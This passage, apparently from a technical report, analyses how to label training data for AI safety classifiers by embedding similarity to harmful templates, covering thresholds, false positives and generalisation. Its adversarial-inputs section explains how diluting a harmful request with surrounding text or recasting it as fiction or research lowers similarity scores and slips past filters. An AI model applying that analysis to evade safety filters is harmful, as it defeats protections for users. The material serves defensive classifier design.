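Other models place translations closer together. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses vectors from inside the language model Gemma-2-2B to compare English texts with their translations into nine languages. In the middle layers, similarity stayed above 0.8 for seven languages and, apart from slight dips, above 0.7 for the other two, Malayalam and Marathi. The size of the language gap therefore depends on the encoder, and a developer has to measure it for each language in the pool.

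Register can matter within a single language. Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on either Singaporean comments or public English datasets. The average F1 was 80.3% with the local comments and 45.3% with the public data. Subject matter and the amount of data probably contributed to the difference, so it only roughly indicates how poorly standard English examples represent local speech.

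### Adversarial inputs

Someone trying to get past a filter can bury a harmful request in other text or recast it as something else. Burying the request works because an embedding summarises the whole text. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) reconstructed each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. On average, the sums accounted for about 88% of the variance.

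This suggests a simple model of dilution. Suppose a request has exactly the same embedding as a template, and the text around it has an embedding at right angles to both. If the request has weight *w* and the surrounding text has weight 1 − *w*, the similarity of the whole text to the template is

$$s = \frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}$$

The similarity is the part of the text's vector that points towards the template, divided by the vector's length. It is 0.71 when the request has half the weight and 0.24 when it has a fifth. Even a request that copies the template exactly needs about 62% of the weight to reach a threshold of 0.85. In real texts, surrounding sentences on different subjects partly cancel each other out, which leaves the request more weight, and sentences on a related subject may themselves resemble the template.

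Lee and colleagues also measured dilution directly. They took 200 texts from each of five collections, inserted meaningless filler, and compared the embeddings before and after. When the filler made up a fifth of the text and came at the end, average similarity to the original stayed above 0.96. When it came at the start, the average was between 0.82 and 0.98, depending on how the encoder represents word order. Small additions therefore leave many texts above a threshold of 0.85. A disguised prompt can contain far more surrounding text than request, which puts it closer to the low end of the formula.

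The same bias towards openings appears in search. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) uses 92,749 questions to test how highly encoders rank the passage that contains the answer. text-embedding-3-large scored 85.2 out of 100 when the answer was in the first 100 characters, but 71.1 when it came after the first 500. Two other encoders, voyage-3-large and NV-embed-v2, lost only about 3 and 2 points. Keyword search lost no accuracy, so later answers were not simply harder to find.

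If a developer splits long texts and scores each passage, a buried request can still match a template. Splitting doesn't help when a request is recast, because no passage states it plainly. A request for criminal instructions in the form of a story uses the vocabulary of fiction throughout, which is why text E in the first table scored only 0.80.

Most of the evidence on recasting comes from other detectors. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* counts harmful requests that used persuasive framing, received an answer, and were missed by both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard, a detector that reads the model's internal state. It reports between 366 and 568 such requests per model. Both detectors use more information about harm than a general-purpose encoder does, so plain similarity is unlikely to do better, but the experiment did not test it.

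Some changes to the surface of a text have little effect. When Tan and colleagues randomly changed capital letters, punctuation and spelling in their test sentences, the F1 of their embedding-based classifier fell only from 87.1% to 85.6%. Deliberate obfuscation can alter text much more than random errors do.

Published work gives little indication of how similarities between plain harmful requests and their disguised versions are distributed. A developer can estimate this from a public test set that pairs the two, by using the plain requests as templates and measuring the share of disguised versions that reach the threshold. This estimate is optimistic because the pool will also contain disguised requests whose plain form no template matches.

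### Novel inputs

A text is novel if no template represents its kind of harm, so novelty depends on both the text and the template set. For example, a request for help with identity theft is novel only if the developer didn't write templates for identity theft. A better encoder can bring a reworded or translated request closer to its template, but it can't add a missing template.

Novel texts don't always score low. Under the highest-similarity rule, a new type of investment fraud may share enough vocabulary with templates for older types to reach the threshold, and it will then be correctly labelled "harmful". But a novel harm in a field unrelated to any template will score about the same as a random text.

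Coverage is also hardest to measure for novel texts, because nobody can write test cases for a harm they haven't thought of. For atypical and adversarial inputs, a developer can write or collect test cases and count how many reach the threshold. A test set built from the same list of categories as the templates has the same gaps, so coverage measured on it will be too high.

### Safe texts that resemble harmful ones

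Similarity by topic also causes harmless texts to be labelled harmful. Advice on protecting a parked car, a news report about a gang of car thieves and a victim's question about insurance all share their subject and much of their vocabulary with a template about stealing a car. If the developer has only harmful templates, any of these texts that reaches the similarity threshold is labelled harmful. The same happens with responses since, as Kadadekar points out, a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt share a topic.

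Finished guard systems make similar mistakes. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which compares commercial services, smaller classifiers and language models used as moderators, calls it a critical and underexplored failure when guards reject harmless content that superficially resembles harmful text. Tests that use only unrelated safe prompts don't reveal this failure. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) compares harmful prompts both with ordinary instructions and with the look-alike prompts from XSTest. With the look-alikes, the signs of harmfulness inside a language model became weaker in languages with less training data. That study trained classifiers on the model's internal vectors and did not use similarity labelling.

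If safe texts on a harmful topic are missing from the training data, a classifier can learn that the topic itself is harmful, even when nobody has mislabelled those texts. The best-documented example comes from research on abusive language.

### Earlier experience with abusive-language datasets

Like developers of safety classifiers, researchers who study abusive language have long struggled to find enough examples. By one estimate, only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so a random sample contains very few. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compares six datasets. For three of them, researchers started with a random sample and added likely abuse, such as more posts by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, they searched for words or chose pages on topics that attract abuse.

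Wiegand and colleagues distinguished explicit abuse, which uses insulting words, from implicit abuse, such as sarcasm and negative stereotypes. They estimated the share of explicit abuse by counting the abusive posts that contained a word from a list of insults.

| Dataset | Source | Collection method | Abusive posts with a listed insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | random sample, boosted | 76.9% |
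| Founta | Twitter | random sample, boosted | 75.9% |
| Razavi | various | random sample, boosted | 64.7% |
| Warner | various | by topic | 51.3% |
| Waseem | Twitter | by topic | 44.4% |
| Kumar | Facebook | by topic | 32.7% |

The datasets collected by topic contained less explicit abuse than the random samples, probably because the search terms mostly named subjects of dispute rather than insults. Wiegand and colleagues leave open why the random samples contain so much explicit abuse. It may be more common on social media, or annotators may notice it more easily.

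In similarity labelling, the direction of the bias therefore depends on what the encoder responds to. An encoder that responds mainly to topic may pick up some indirectly worded harm on the templates' subjects while missing blunt requests on other subjects. One that relies heavily on wording would favour texts that use the templates' terms. A developer can't assume that the labelled set will over-represent explicit harm, and has to check by counting the explicit and indirect examples.

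Selecting tweets by topic led to false alarms. The Waseem dataset contained many tweets about women as football commentators, and words such as "football" and "sport" occurred almost exclusively in the abusive ones. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new randomly chosen tweets containing "football" or "sport". The classifier flagged 70% of them, but a manual check found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive. At least 325 of the 350 flagged tweets were therefore false alarms.

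The usual test, which trains and evaluates a classifier on different parts of the same dataset, had hidden the problem. Wiegand and colleagues got an F1 of 80.5 on this test, but only 74.7 after removing 25 topic words with no real connection to abuse. The selection had also concentrated the data on a few people. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two others more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising the topics these three users wrote about most.

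The analogy with similarity labelling is imperfect because people labelled the tweets in these datasets, so the bias came from the selection and not from an automatic labelling rule. In similarity labelling, the same score selects a text and labels it. An annotator could still label a harmless football tweet "not abusive" after a search had returned it, whereas similarity labelling gives a harmful label to any harmless text close enough to a harmful template, which reinforces the link between topic and harm.

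The comparison also mixes the effect of the collection method with that of the source, since the posts came from different websites. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated these two effects. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from two large collections, one of Wikipedia comments and one from the platform Civil Comments. Some samples were drawn at random and others by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". Both collections had probably been gathered by boosted random sampling.

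A classifier trained and tested on Wikipedia samples had an F1 on abusive posts of 65.6 when the samples were selected randomly and 52.0 when they were selected by topic. On Civil Comments, F1 was 33.7 and 28.9, respectively. Abuse was therefore harder to detect in the topic samples from both sources. Wikipedia's topic samples contained fewer abusive posts than its random samples, which may partly explain the lower score. A shortage of examples does not explain the lower score on Civil Comments, where the topic samples contained more abusive posts.

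Results differed more between the two sources than between the two methods. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the texts can matter more than how researchers sample from it, although the two collections also defined abuse differently. Results also depended on the topic. When they selected Civil Comments posts by the single word "Trump", the share of abusive posts rose from 9.3% to 13.6%, and F1 on abusive posts rose from 28.9 to 38.9.

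Implicit abuse remained a problem after these studies. Wiegand et al.'s position paper *Implicitly abusive language* argues that existing datasets make implicit abuse difficult to learn, and proposes dividing it into subtypes and studying each one separately. Safety-classifier developers can do the same with atypical harmful texts, since a single coverage figure for all of them could hide a subtype that never reaches the threshold.

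## Setting the threshold and treating the unlabelled remainder

The threshold affects how many labels a developer gets, how many are wrong, and which harmful texts they cover. An invented pool of 100,000 prompts shows how these effects are linked. It contains 2,000 harmful prompts: 1,200 plain, 500 atypical, 250 adversarial and 50 novel. The developer has only harmful templates and tries thresholds of 0.80 and 0.65. The percentages in brackets are the shares of each group that the rule labels harmful.

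| | Pool | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,200 | 840 (70%) | 1,140 (95%) |
| Atypical | 500 | 80 (16%) | 250 (50%) |
| Adversarial | 250 | 10 (4%) | 50 (20%) |
| Novel | 50 | 0 (0%) | 2 (4%) |
| All harmful prompts | 2,000 | 930 (46.5%) | 1,442 (72.1%) |
| Safe prompts | 98,000 | 70 (0.07%) | 2,400 (2.4%) |
| Precision of the harmful labels | – | 93% | 37.5% |
| Plain share of the harmful prompts | 60% | 90.3% | 79.1% |
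| Adversarial share of the harmful prompts | 12.5% | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The lower threshold adds 512 harmful prompts and 2,330 safe ones, so only 18% of the additional labels are correct. Coverage improves much more than the make-up of the labelled set, because 300 of the 512 harmful prompts are plain. Adversarial prompts rise from 1.1% to 3.5% of the correctly labelled prompts, still far below their 12.5% share of the pool. The lower threshold also adds 58 false labels for each additional adversarial prompt.

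Lowering the threshold further would reduce the coverage bias but also lower precision. A threshold of −1 would remove the bias entirely by labelling the whole pool harmful, but precision would then be 2%.

Precision also depends on how common harmful prompts are in the pool, so a threshold that works on a test set may fail on real traffic. If the developer had tried the 0.65 threshold on a test set in which half the prompts were harmful, with the same coverage and false-match rate, precision would have been about 97%, compared with 37.5% in the pool.

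### What to do with the remainder

At a threshold of 0.80, 99,000 prompts get no label, and 1,070 of them are harmful. If the developer labels all 99,000 safe, 98.9% of those labels are correct, but the safe class contains more harmful prompts (1,070) than the harmful class does (930).

The errors also fall mostly on the groups with the fewest correct labels. The training data would contain 840 plain harmful prompts labelled harmful and 360 labelled safe, compared with 80 and 420 for atypical prompts and 10 and 240 for adversarial prompts. A classifier that fits these labels learns to classify disguised requests as safe. At a threshold of 0.65, the safe class contains only 558 harmful prompts, but adversarial prompts labelled safe still outnumber those labelled harmful by four to one.

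A developer can limit this damage by using only a sample of the remainder. A random 1,000 of the 99,000 prompts would contain about 11 harmful ones, including two or three adversarial ones, compared with the 10 adversarial prompts in the harmful class. Weighting harmful labels more heavily during training shifts the balance in the same way. However, sampling discards most of the safe examples, including many of the harmless prompts on harmful topics that are particularly important for training a classifier.

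If the developer can get safe examples elsewhere, discarding the remainder avoids the false safe labels. In the invented pool, though, it would also remove 96% of the adversarial prompts and all the novel ones from training. Liu and Liu (2025), in *When Confidence Fails*, describe the same problem in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. They argue that dropping low-confidence predictions leaves a model without guidance in borderline and complex regions, which are typically crucial for improving it. They instead hide some of the pixels the model labels reliably, so that it has to infer them from the uncertain pixels around them. This works because neighbouring pixels belong to the same scene, whereas separate prompts in a pool give each other no such context.

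A developer can postpone the decision by training on the confident labels and keeping the remainder as unlabelled data for human review, later rounds of labelling, or methods that learn from positive and unlabelled examples. *DiCaP* (2025), a method for items that can belong to several classes at once, uses two confidence thresholds per class. Items above the upper threshold count as members of the class, items below the lower one count as non-members, and items in between are left out of supervised training. The upper threshold is the midpoint between the highest and lowest confidence scores of labelled examples that belong to the class, and the lower threshold is the same midpoint for labelled examples that don't.

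The same rule could use similarity scores. If the labelled harmful texts scored between 0.50 and 0.90 and the safe ones between 0.10 and 0.60, the thresholds would be the midpoints, 0.70 and 0.35. Each midpoint depends on only two examples, so one mislabelled or unusual text can move it a long way. The middle band also keeps harmful texts from being labelled safe only if they narrowly miss the upper threshold. A novel harmful text that scores about the same as a random text falls below the lower threshold and is labelled safe.

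Human review of a middle band takes fairly little work for each harmful prompt found. In the invented pool, 2,842 prompts score between 0.65 and 0.80, and 512 of them are harmful, so a reviewer finds one harmful prompt for every five or six read. In a random sample of the whole pool, the reviewer would have to read 50 to find one. However, 200 of the 250 adversarial prompts and 48 of the 50 novel ones score below 0.65, where a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 172 prompts to find a harmful one.

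### The case for a strict threshold

The best evidence for preferring fewer, cleaner labels comes from Lang and colleagues. They began with training sets that simple rules had already labelled and tested whether a classifier would do better with part of the set removed. To choose what to remove, they used the cut statistic, an older measure that checks whether an example has the same label as its neighbours:

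1. Embed all the labelled examples with a pretrained language model.
2. Link each example to its 20 nearest neighbours. Give the link between examples *i* and *j* the weight *w*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + *d*ᵢⱼ), where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between their embeddings, so that close neighbours count for more.
3. Call a link "cut" if its two examples have different labels, and let *J*ᵢ be the total weight of the cut links of example *i*.
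4. Compare *J*ᵢ with the value expected if the labels had been handed out at random. If *r*ᵢ is the share of all examples with the same label as example *i*, the comparison is

$$Z_i = \frac{J_i-(1-r_i)\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sqrt{r_i(1-r_i)\sum_j w_{ij}^2}}$$

5. Rank the examples by *Z*ᵢ and keep those with the lowest values. A labelled validation set determines what fraction to keep.

Suppose 30% of the labels are harmful and a text has four neighbours, each with a weight of 0.5. If the text is labelled harmful and one neighbour has a different label, *J*ᵢ is 0.5 and the expected value is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which gives a *Z*ᵢ of about −1.96. If the text is labelled safe and one neighbour has a different label, the expected value is 0.6 and *Z*ᵢ is about −0.22. The harmful label ranks as more reliable because a text with the rarer label would rarely have three matching neighbours out of four by chance.

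Lang and colleagues tested 70 combinations of seven text datasets, five ways of combining the labelling rules and two language models. Selection improved average accuracy in 61 of them, and the mean gain over all 70 was 3.65 percentage points. The largest gain was 19 points, from 72.0% to 91.1%, on a task of identifying how two things in a sentence are related. On a news-topic dataset with the language model BERT, no result changed by more than 0.7 points. A validation set of 100 examples was enough to choose the fraction of labels to keep, and without one, keeping 60% gave a median gain of 1.7 points. Giving suspect examples their neighbours' majority label instead of removing them mostly failed to help.

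These results are a reason to clean the labels, but not necessarily to raise the similarity threshold. The cut statistic removes examples whose labels differ from those of their neighbours, and these are not necessarily the examples furthest from a template. A developer could therefore set a moderate threshold and then use the cut statistic to filter the labelled examples. This requires labels of both classes, because no neighbours can have different labels if every text is labelled harmful.

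A different encoder would probably make the check more useful, because texts close to the same template in one encoder's space tend to be close to each other there too. The choice of encoder can greatly affect accuracy, which rose from 81.9% to 87.2% on film reviews when Lang and colleagues selected the labels with a version of BERT fine-tuned on a different sentiment dataset.

Cleaning can also make coverage bias worse. If one of the ten labelled adversarial prompts is a story, its neighbours may be harmless stories labelled safe. The cut statistic would then discard it even though its label is correct. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that selection may keep only "easy" examples and further bias the data. They recommend testing the classifier on correctly labelled data from the full distribution.

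They also prove a bound that makes the trade-off explicit in a special case. Let *α* be the share of harmful labels that are wrong, *γ* the share of safe labels that are wrong, and *m* the number of labels in the smaller class. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the trained classifier's error exceeds the best achievable error by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{V}{m}}$$

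Error here means the average of the two classes' error rates, and *V* is larger for more flexible classifiers. Wrong labels increase the left factor, and additional labels reduce the right factor.

In the invented pool, with the whole remainder labelled safe, *α* is 0.07, *γ* is 0.011 and *m* is 1,000 at a threshold of 0.80. At 0.65, they are 0.625, 0.006 and 3,842. The bound is 0.034√*V* at 0.80 and 0.044√*V* at 0.65, so the stricter threshold has the better guarantee even with about a quarter as many harmful labels.

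The proof assumes, however, that among texts of the same true class, the information the labelling rule uses is independent of the classifier's input. That can be roughly true when the rules use a radiologist's notes and the classifier uses the X-ray. But in similarity labelling, both use the same text, and plain harmful prompts get labels more often than disguised ones. The assumption rules out coverage bias, so the bound can't account for the effect of the examples a strict threshold leaves out.

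### Accurate labels that add little

A study of cloud photographs shows that accurate labels can be nearly useless. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish seven types of sky, using between 1% and 40% of the labels for 10,000 images. They then used it to label the remaining images and kept the predictions it made with a confidence of at least 0.95. These predictions covered 34.5% to 66.6% of the remaining images and were correct 94.6% to 97.7% of the time.

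To isolate the effect of the new labels, Bou Dagher and colleagues continued training two copies of each classifier for the same number of steps. One copy used the hand-labelled images plus the new labels, and the other used only the hand-labelled images. Across the six label budgets, the copy with the new labels scored on average between 0.65 points lower and 0.12 points higher than the other.

The result for the smallest budget is the most informative because accuracy had room to improve. With 100 hand-labelled images and about 3,400 automatic labels, the classifier reached 64.6% accuracy, compared with 65.0% for a copy trained without the automatic labels. A classifier trained on all 10,000 hand labels reached 73.5%.

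Bou Dagher and colleagues favour the explanation that the threshold selected easy images. At the smallest budget, it accepted 71.5% of the clear skies but only 4.3% of the mixed ones, which contain several kinds of cloud. The label was correct for 99.3% of the images labelled "clear sky", but for only a third of the few labelled "mixed". The overall accuracy of 94.6% hid these differences because it came mainly from common, easily recognised types.

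Hand labels for the difficult images were more useful. When people labelled the images the classifier was least certain about, F1 on mixed skies at the 40% budget was 51.1, compared with 37.6 when they labelled the same number of randomly chosen images. Overall accuracy hardly changed (73.3% against 73.0%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the improvement.

The sky study is an imperfect comparison for similarity labelling because its classifier chose the labels itself, so they mostly confirmed what it had already learned. In similarity labelling, a separate encoder produces the scores, and a classifier trained from scratch can learn a lot from the first few hundred plain examples. The study's result applies more directly to later rounds, when the classifier already recognises plain requests and the developer adds thousands more.

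Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, question whether any fixed confidence threshold can separate good labels from bad ones. A low threshold admits many errors, while a high one leaves too few examples. Their method also looks at how a model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. With *K* classes, it computes

$$v = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq k'}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

where *k*′ is the most probable class and *p̄* is the average probability of the others. Suppose a model with four classes gives its first choice a probability of 0.91. If the others have 0.03 each, *v* is 0. If one competitor has the whole 0.09, *v* is 0.0018, and the method treats the prediction as less reliable although the confidence is the same.

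Liu and colleagues separated the effects of the two criteria in an image segmentation test. They measured performance by how much the predicted regions overlapped the true ones, with a maximum score of 100.

| Pseudo-labels used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Above 0.95 and accepted by CoVar | 78.9 |
| The same, plus those above 0.95 that CoVar rejects | 77.2 |
| The same as the first row, plus those below 0.95 that CoVar accepts | 79.8 |

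The second row shows the ordinary fixed threshold, which admitted labels that reduced performance and excluded others that would have improved it. The differences are small, though, and the fixed threshold scored 78.0 on the same data split in a separate comparison in the paper.

Liu and colleagues also report that small changes in the threshold matter. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 10.5% at a threshold of 0.94, 8.8% at 0.95 and 9.9% at 0.96, compared with 4.75% for their own method, CoVar. But in the paper's main comparison, FixMatch, an established method that also uses a fixed threshold of 0.95, had an error rate of 5.02%. A fixed threshold can therefore come close to CoVar if the rest of the training procedure is good.

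CoVar can't be applied directly to a choice between harmful and safe, because there is only one other class and *v* is therefore always zero. The nearest equivalent in similarity labelling is to check how close a text is to the templates of the opposite class, as the difference score does.

None of these experiments used safety data or labelled texts by their similarity to templates, so they support only a cautious inference. A strict threshold seems a reasonable way to get a first set of labels, but developers shouldn't expect more labels of the same kind to teach the classifier to recognise disguised requests.

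The best way to choose a threshold is by experiment. *SemiScope* (2026), a paper on security classification, searches the range from 0.5 to 0.99 for its confidence threshold. A developer can do the same by labelling the pool at several similarity thresholds, training a classifier on each result and comparing the classifiers on hand-labelled prompts. If those prompts are nearly all plain, the comparison will favour whichever threshold works best for plain requests.

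### Separate thresholds for categories and templates

A single threshold can be too strict for one kind of harm and too loose for another. Templates about car theft have many harmless neighbours, but templates that ask for a private person's home address may have fewer. The developer could then set a high threshold for car theft and a lower one for home addresses, and get more correct labels at the same overall precision.

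Research on pseudo-labelling gives a related reason for separate thresholds. *DialogGraph-LLM* (2025), on recognising the purpose of recorded conversations, notes that rare classes seldom pass a fixed high confidence threshold. It sets each class's threshold using the model's overall confidence and its estimate of how common the class is.

*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026) suggests using different confidence thresholds for larger and smaller classes, for example 0.85 and 0.75, and never going below 0.70. After one round of added labels, its classifier, trained on 3,467 labelled tweets, had an average confidence of 0.94 on tweets it assigned to a majority class and 0.87 on those it assigned to a smaller one. For extreme cases, the paper proposes capping the number of new labels per class. A cap is also useful in similarity labelling, because one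 template with many near-copies in the pool can otherwise supply most of the labelled set.

Setting these thresholds requires hand-labelled texts. *ThreshGuide* (2026), on identifying organs in medical scans, sorts the labelled examples that the model assigns to a class by confidence and scores each possible threshold by a combination of precision and coverage. The combination gives more weight to precision in classes where the model makes many errors. For similarity labelling, a developer could adapt this as follows:

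1. Score the pool and assign each text to the category of its closest template.
2. Within each category, divide the texts into bands by score, such as 0.80 and above, 0.75 to 0.80, and 0.70 to 0.75.
3. Label a random sample from each band by hand.
4. Move down from the highest band and stop before the first one whose precision is too low.
5. Check the precision of the final labels on a new sample, because the sample used to choose a threshold tends to make it look better than it is.

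Step 4 uses the precision of each band rather than of all texts above a threshold, because high precision in an upper band can hide low precision in a lower one. In the invented pool, precision is 37.5% for all texts above 0.65 but only 18% for those between 0.65 and 0.80.

The labelling effort limits how finely a developer can divide the templates. With 50 texts per band, an estimated precision of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Using four bands for each of twelve categories would require 2,400 hand labels, which is feasible, but doing the same for each of 200 templates would require 40,000, at which point the developer could label a training set by hand instead. Thresholds for single templates therefore make sense mainly for the few that produce many false matches, and it may be simpler to rewrite or remove those templates.

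*Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) trains the model so that its predictions on unlabelled data match the known class proportions, without changing the threshold. Compared with FixMatch, this method found more members of the rarest class and about as many of the most common one. Developers of safety classifiers seldom know how common each kind of harm is, so they would first have to estimate the proportions from a random sample.

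Common classes can still dominate even when each class has its own threshold. *RBMatch* (2026), which finds buildings in images, lowers the threshold for buildings when the model is uncertain about them, but most of the selected pixels still show background, so it also gives the rarer class more weight in training.

A developer who knows each group's coverage can apply the same correction to the invented pool. At a threshold of 0.80, restoring the pool's proportions would require a weight of 1.43 for each labelled plain prompt, 6.25 for each atypical one and 25 for each adversarial one. The ten labelled adversarial prompts would then count as much as 250, but they would contain no more disguises than before, and one wrong label among them would also count 25 times. *SemiScope* warns of a similar effect when developers generate artificial examples around wrongly labelled ones. The novel prompts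 can't be weighted because none of them has a label.

Separate thresholds also help little with unusual or disguised requests within a category. An adversarial request for help with car theft has the same closest template as the harmless questions about video games, so lowering the threshold for that category gives both the same label.

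## Whether the trained classifier generalises to inputs that got no label

At a threshold of 0.80, 1,070 of the 2,000 harmful prompts in the invented pool get no harmful label. A classifier trained on the other 930 may still recognise many of them, because most developers start from a pretrained language model or encoder, which has already learned that "break into a parked car" and "get past the lock on somebody's vehicle" mean much the same.

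The difficulty depends on what the developer did with the remainder. If the remainder stayed out of training, the classifier has to extend what it learned to texts without labels. If the developer labelled it all safe, the classifier has to contradict its own training data. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study both cases. They call success on unlabelled texts coverage expansion and success on wrongly labelled ones pseudolabel correction. (The same three researchers ran the tests of the cut statistic.)

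### Labels from two keywords

Lang and colleagues tested both effects on film reviews with a deliberately crude rule. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the encoders in Kadadekar's tests. The classifier's error rates in the table are the worst of five training runs.

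| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the labelled reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Classifier's errors on labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Classifier's errors on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The classifier did much better than guessing, which would be wrong half the time, on reviews that contain neither of the two words used to assign labels. It also correctly classified most of the mislabelled negative reviews. But its error rate on negative reviews was four times as high outside the labelled set as inside it. On positive reviews, its error rate was slightly lower outside the labelled set, perhaps because a third of the labels inside were wrong.

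Film reviews are a favourable case for generalisation because someone who hates a film usually says so in several ways. The labelled reviews therefore contain many other words that reveal the verdict. But plain requests for help with a crime may contain few of the features that would help a classifier recognise a disguised request.

### The expansion bound

Lang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the classifier's error on unlabelled texts. It applies to one true class at a time, for example harmful texts, and uses these quantities:

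- *S*, the covered set, contains the harmful texts that got a label, whether right or wrong. *T*, the uncovered set, contains those that got none.
- *α* is the share of *S* with the wrong label, "safe". It must be below one half.
- *e*, the weak error, is the share of *S* on which the trained classifier disagrees with the label the text was given.
- The neighbourhood of a text is the set of its close variants, such as its fluent paraphrases or all texts within a set distance in embedding space.
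- *r* is the share of *T* at which the classifier is not robust. It is robust at a text if it makes the same prediction for the text and all its neighbours.
- *c*, the expansion, measures how well the unlabelled texts connect to the labelled ones. Take any group of unlabelled texts that a classifier of the chosen type could get wrong while being robust at them. If the group makes up more than a share *q* of *T*, its neighbours must include at least *c* times that share of the correctly labelled texts. With *c* at 0.8, a group that makes up 20% of *T* must have neighbours among at least 16% of them. The same must hold between the unlabelled texts that the classifier gets right and the wrongly labelled ones.

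If *e* + *r* is less than *c*(1 − *q* − *α*), then

$$\text{error on } T \;\le\; \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right) r \;+\; \max\left(q,\ \frac{e-c\,\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}\right)$$

The proof turns errors on unlabelled texts into disagreements on labelled ones:

1. Let *u* be the share of *T* that the classifier gets wrong and at which it is robust. If *u* is more than *q*, at least a share *cu* of the correctly labelled texts are neighbours of these texts.
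2. Because the classifier is robust, it makes the same wrong prediction for those neighbours and so disagrees with their correct labels.
3. The texts it gets right and at which it is robust make up 1 − *r* − *u* of *T*. At least a share *c*(1 − *r* − *u*) of the wrongly labelled texts are their neighbours. The classifier gets these right too, and so disagrees with their wrong labels.
4. Correct labels make up 1 − *α* of *S* and wrong ones *α*, so *e* ≥ *c*(1 − *α*)*u* + *cα*(1 − *r* − *u*).
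5. Solving for *u*, and adding *r* for the texts at which the classifier is not robust, gives the bound.

The table shows how the guarantee depends on the expansion when *α* is 0.10, *e* is 0.12, and *r* and *q* are both 0.05. The last column uses the guarantee from a weaker theorem in the same paper, *r* + max(*q*, *e*/(*c*(1 − *α*))), which requires only links to correctly labelled texts.

| Expansion *c* | Error on unlabelled texts at most | With links to correct labels only |
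|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 49% |
| 0.1 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

At an expansion of 0.3, the guarantee is hardly better than guessing, and at 0.2 or below the main theorem no longer applies. At the other extreme, the labelling rule uses one part of each example, the classifier uses only another part, and the two parts are independent within each true class. Then *c* is 1, *q* and *r* are 0, and the bound falls to 2.5%. Unlike the earlier X-ray example, similarity labelling does not come close to this case.

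For the film reviews, Lang and colleagues calculated error bounds of 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones, compared with actual errors of 16% and 29%. Both bounds match the second term of the formula alone, so the calculation seems to assume that the classifier is robust at every review. The bound for negative reviews is also sensitive to small changes in the weak error. With the published (rounded) values, increasing the weak error from 12% to 12.5% would raise the bound by about 14 percentage points.

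A developer can estimate some of these quantities with few or no hand labels. The weak error needs none, and *α* needs a small hand-labelled sample. To estimate robustness, the developer can paraphrase unlabelled texts and count how often the prediction changes. If 1% of a text's paraphrases change the prediction on average, then at most 5% of texts can have more than a fifth of their paraphrases change it. Lang and colleagues extend the bound to this looser kind of robustness, but their extension requires a stronger form of expansion.

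Expansion is much harder to measure, because it depends on the worst group of errors that any classifier of the chosen type could make. Lang and colleagues approximated it by retraining on many samples and keeping the lowest expansion they found. They also needed the true labels of unlabelled reviews. A developer who has those labels can measure the classifier's error directly, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the error than for estimating it.

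The limit on *α* also shows why labelling the whole remainder safe is risky. At a threshold of 0.80, doing so mislabels 53.5% of the harmful prompts in the invented pool, so the theory gives no reason to expect the classifier to correct them. At 0.65, it mislabels 27.9%, and the classifier might correct them.

### Which harmful texts have labelled neighbours

Many atypical texts probably have labelled neighbours. If a request narrowly misses the threshold because of a slang term or an unusual sentence structure, a paraphrase of it may well reach it. A classifier that treats the two alike will then classify both correctly. This is less certain for texts several paraphrases away from any labelled text, since the bound counts only direct neighbours. A developer can define neighbourhoods more broadly, but that makes it harder for the classifier to be robust across them.

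Adversarial texts vary more. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which classifies prompts by their embeddings, distinguishes two ways of disguising a harmful request. Adding a meaningless string to the end barely moves the embedding, because the harmful instruction still largely determines it. Presenting the request as research or education moves the embedding to a region between the harmful and the benign prompts. When both classes have templates, this region is the middle band, which similarity labelling leaves unlabelled.

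*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) explains how a classifier could still learn to recognise texts that got no label. Building on the expansion theory, the paper divides the features of a text into easy patterns, which the labelling model can use, and hard patterns, which it can't. A text with both gets a reliable label because of the easy pattern, and a more capable model can learn the hard pattern from that text and then recognise texts that contain only the hard pattern. In the paper's experiments with fine-tuned language models and with weak supervision, generalisation rose with the share of texts that contained both patterns.

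Suppose a prompt asks for a story in which a thief explains how to break into a parked car. The prompt has a fictional frame, but it also contains a nearly plain request, which may bring it above the threshold. A classifier trained on enough prompts like this could learn to recognise text E in the first table, where an old thief teaches his nephew the trade and nobody asks for instructions directly. It could also learn to treat stories as harmful, so the training data need harmless stories labelled safe.

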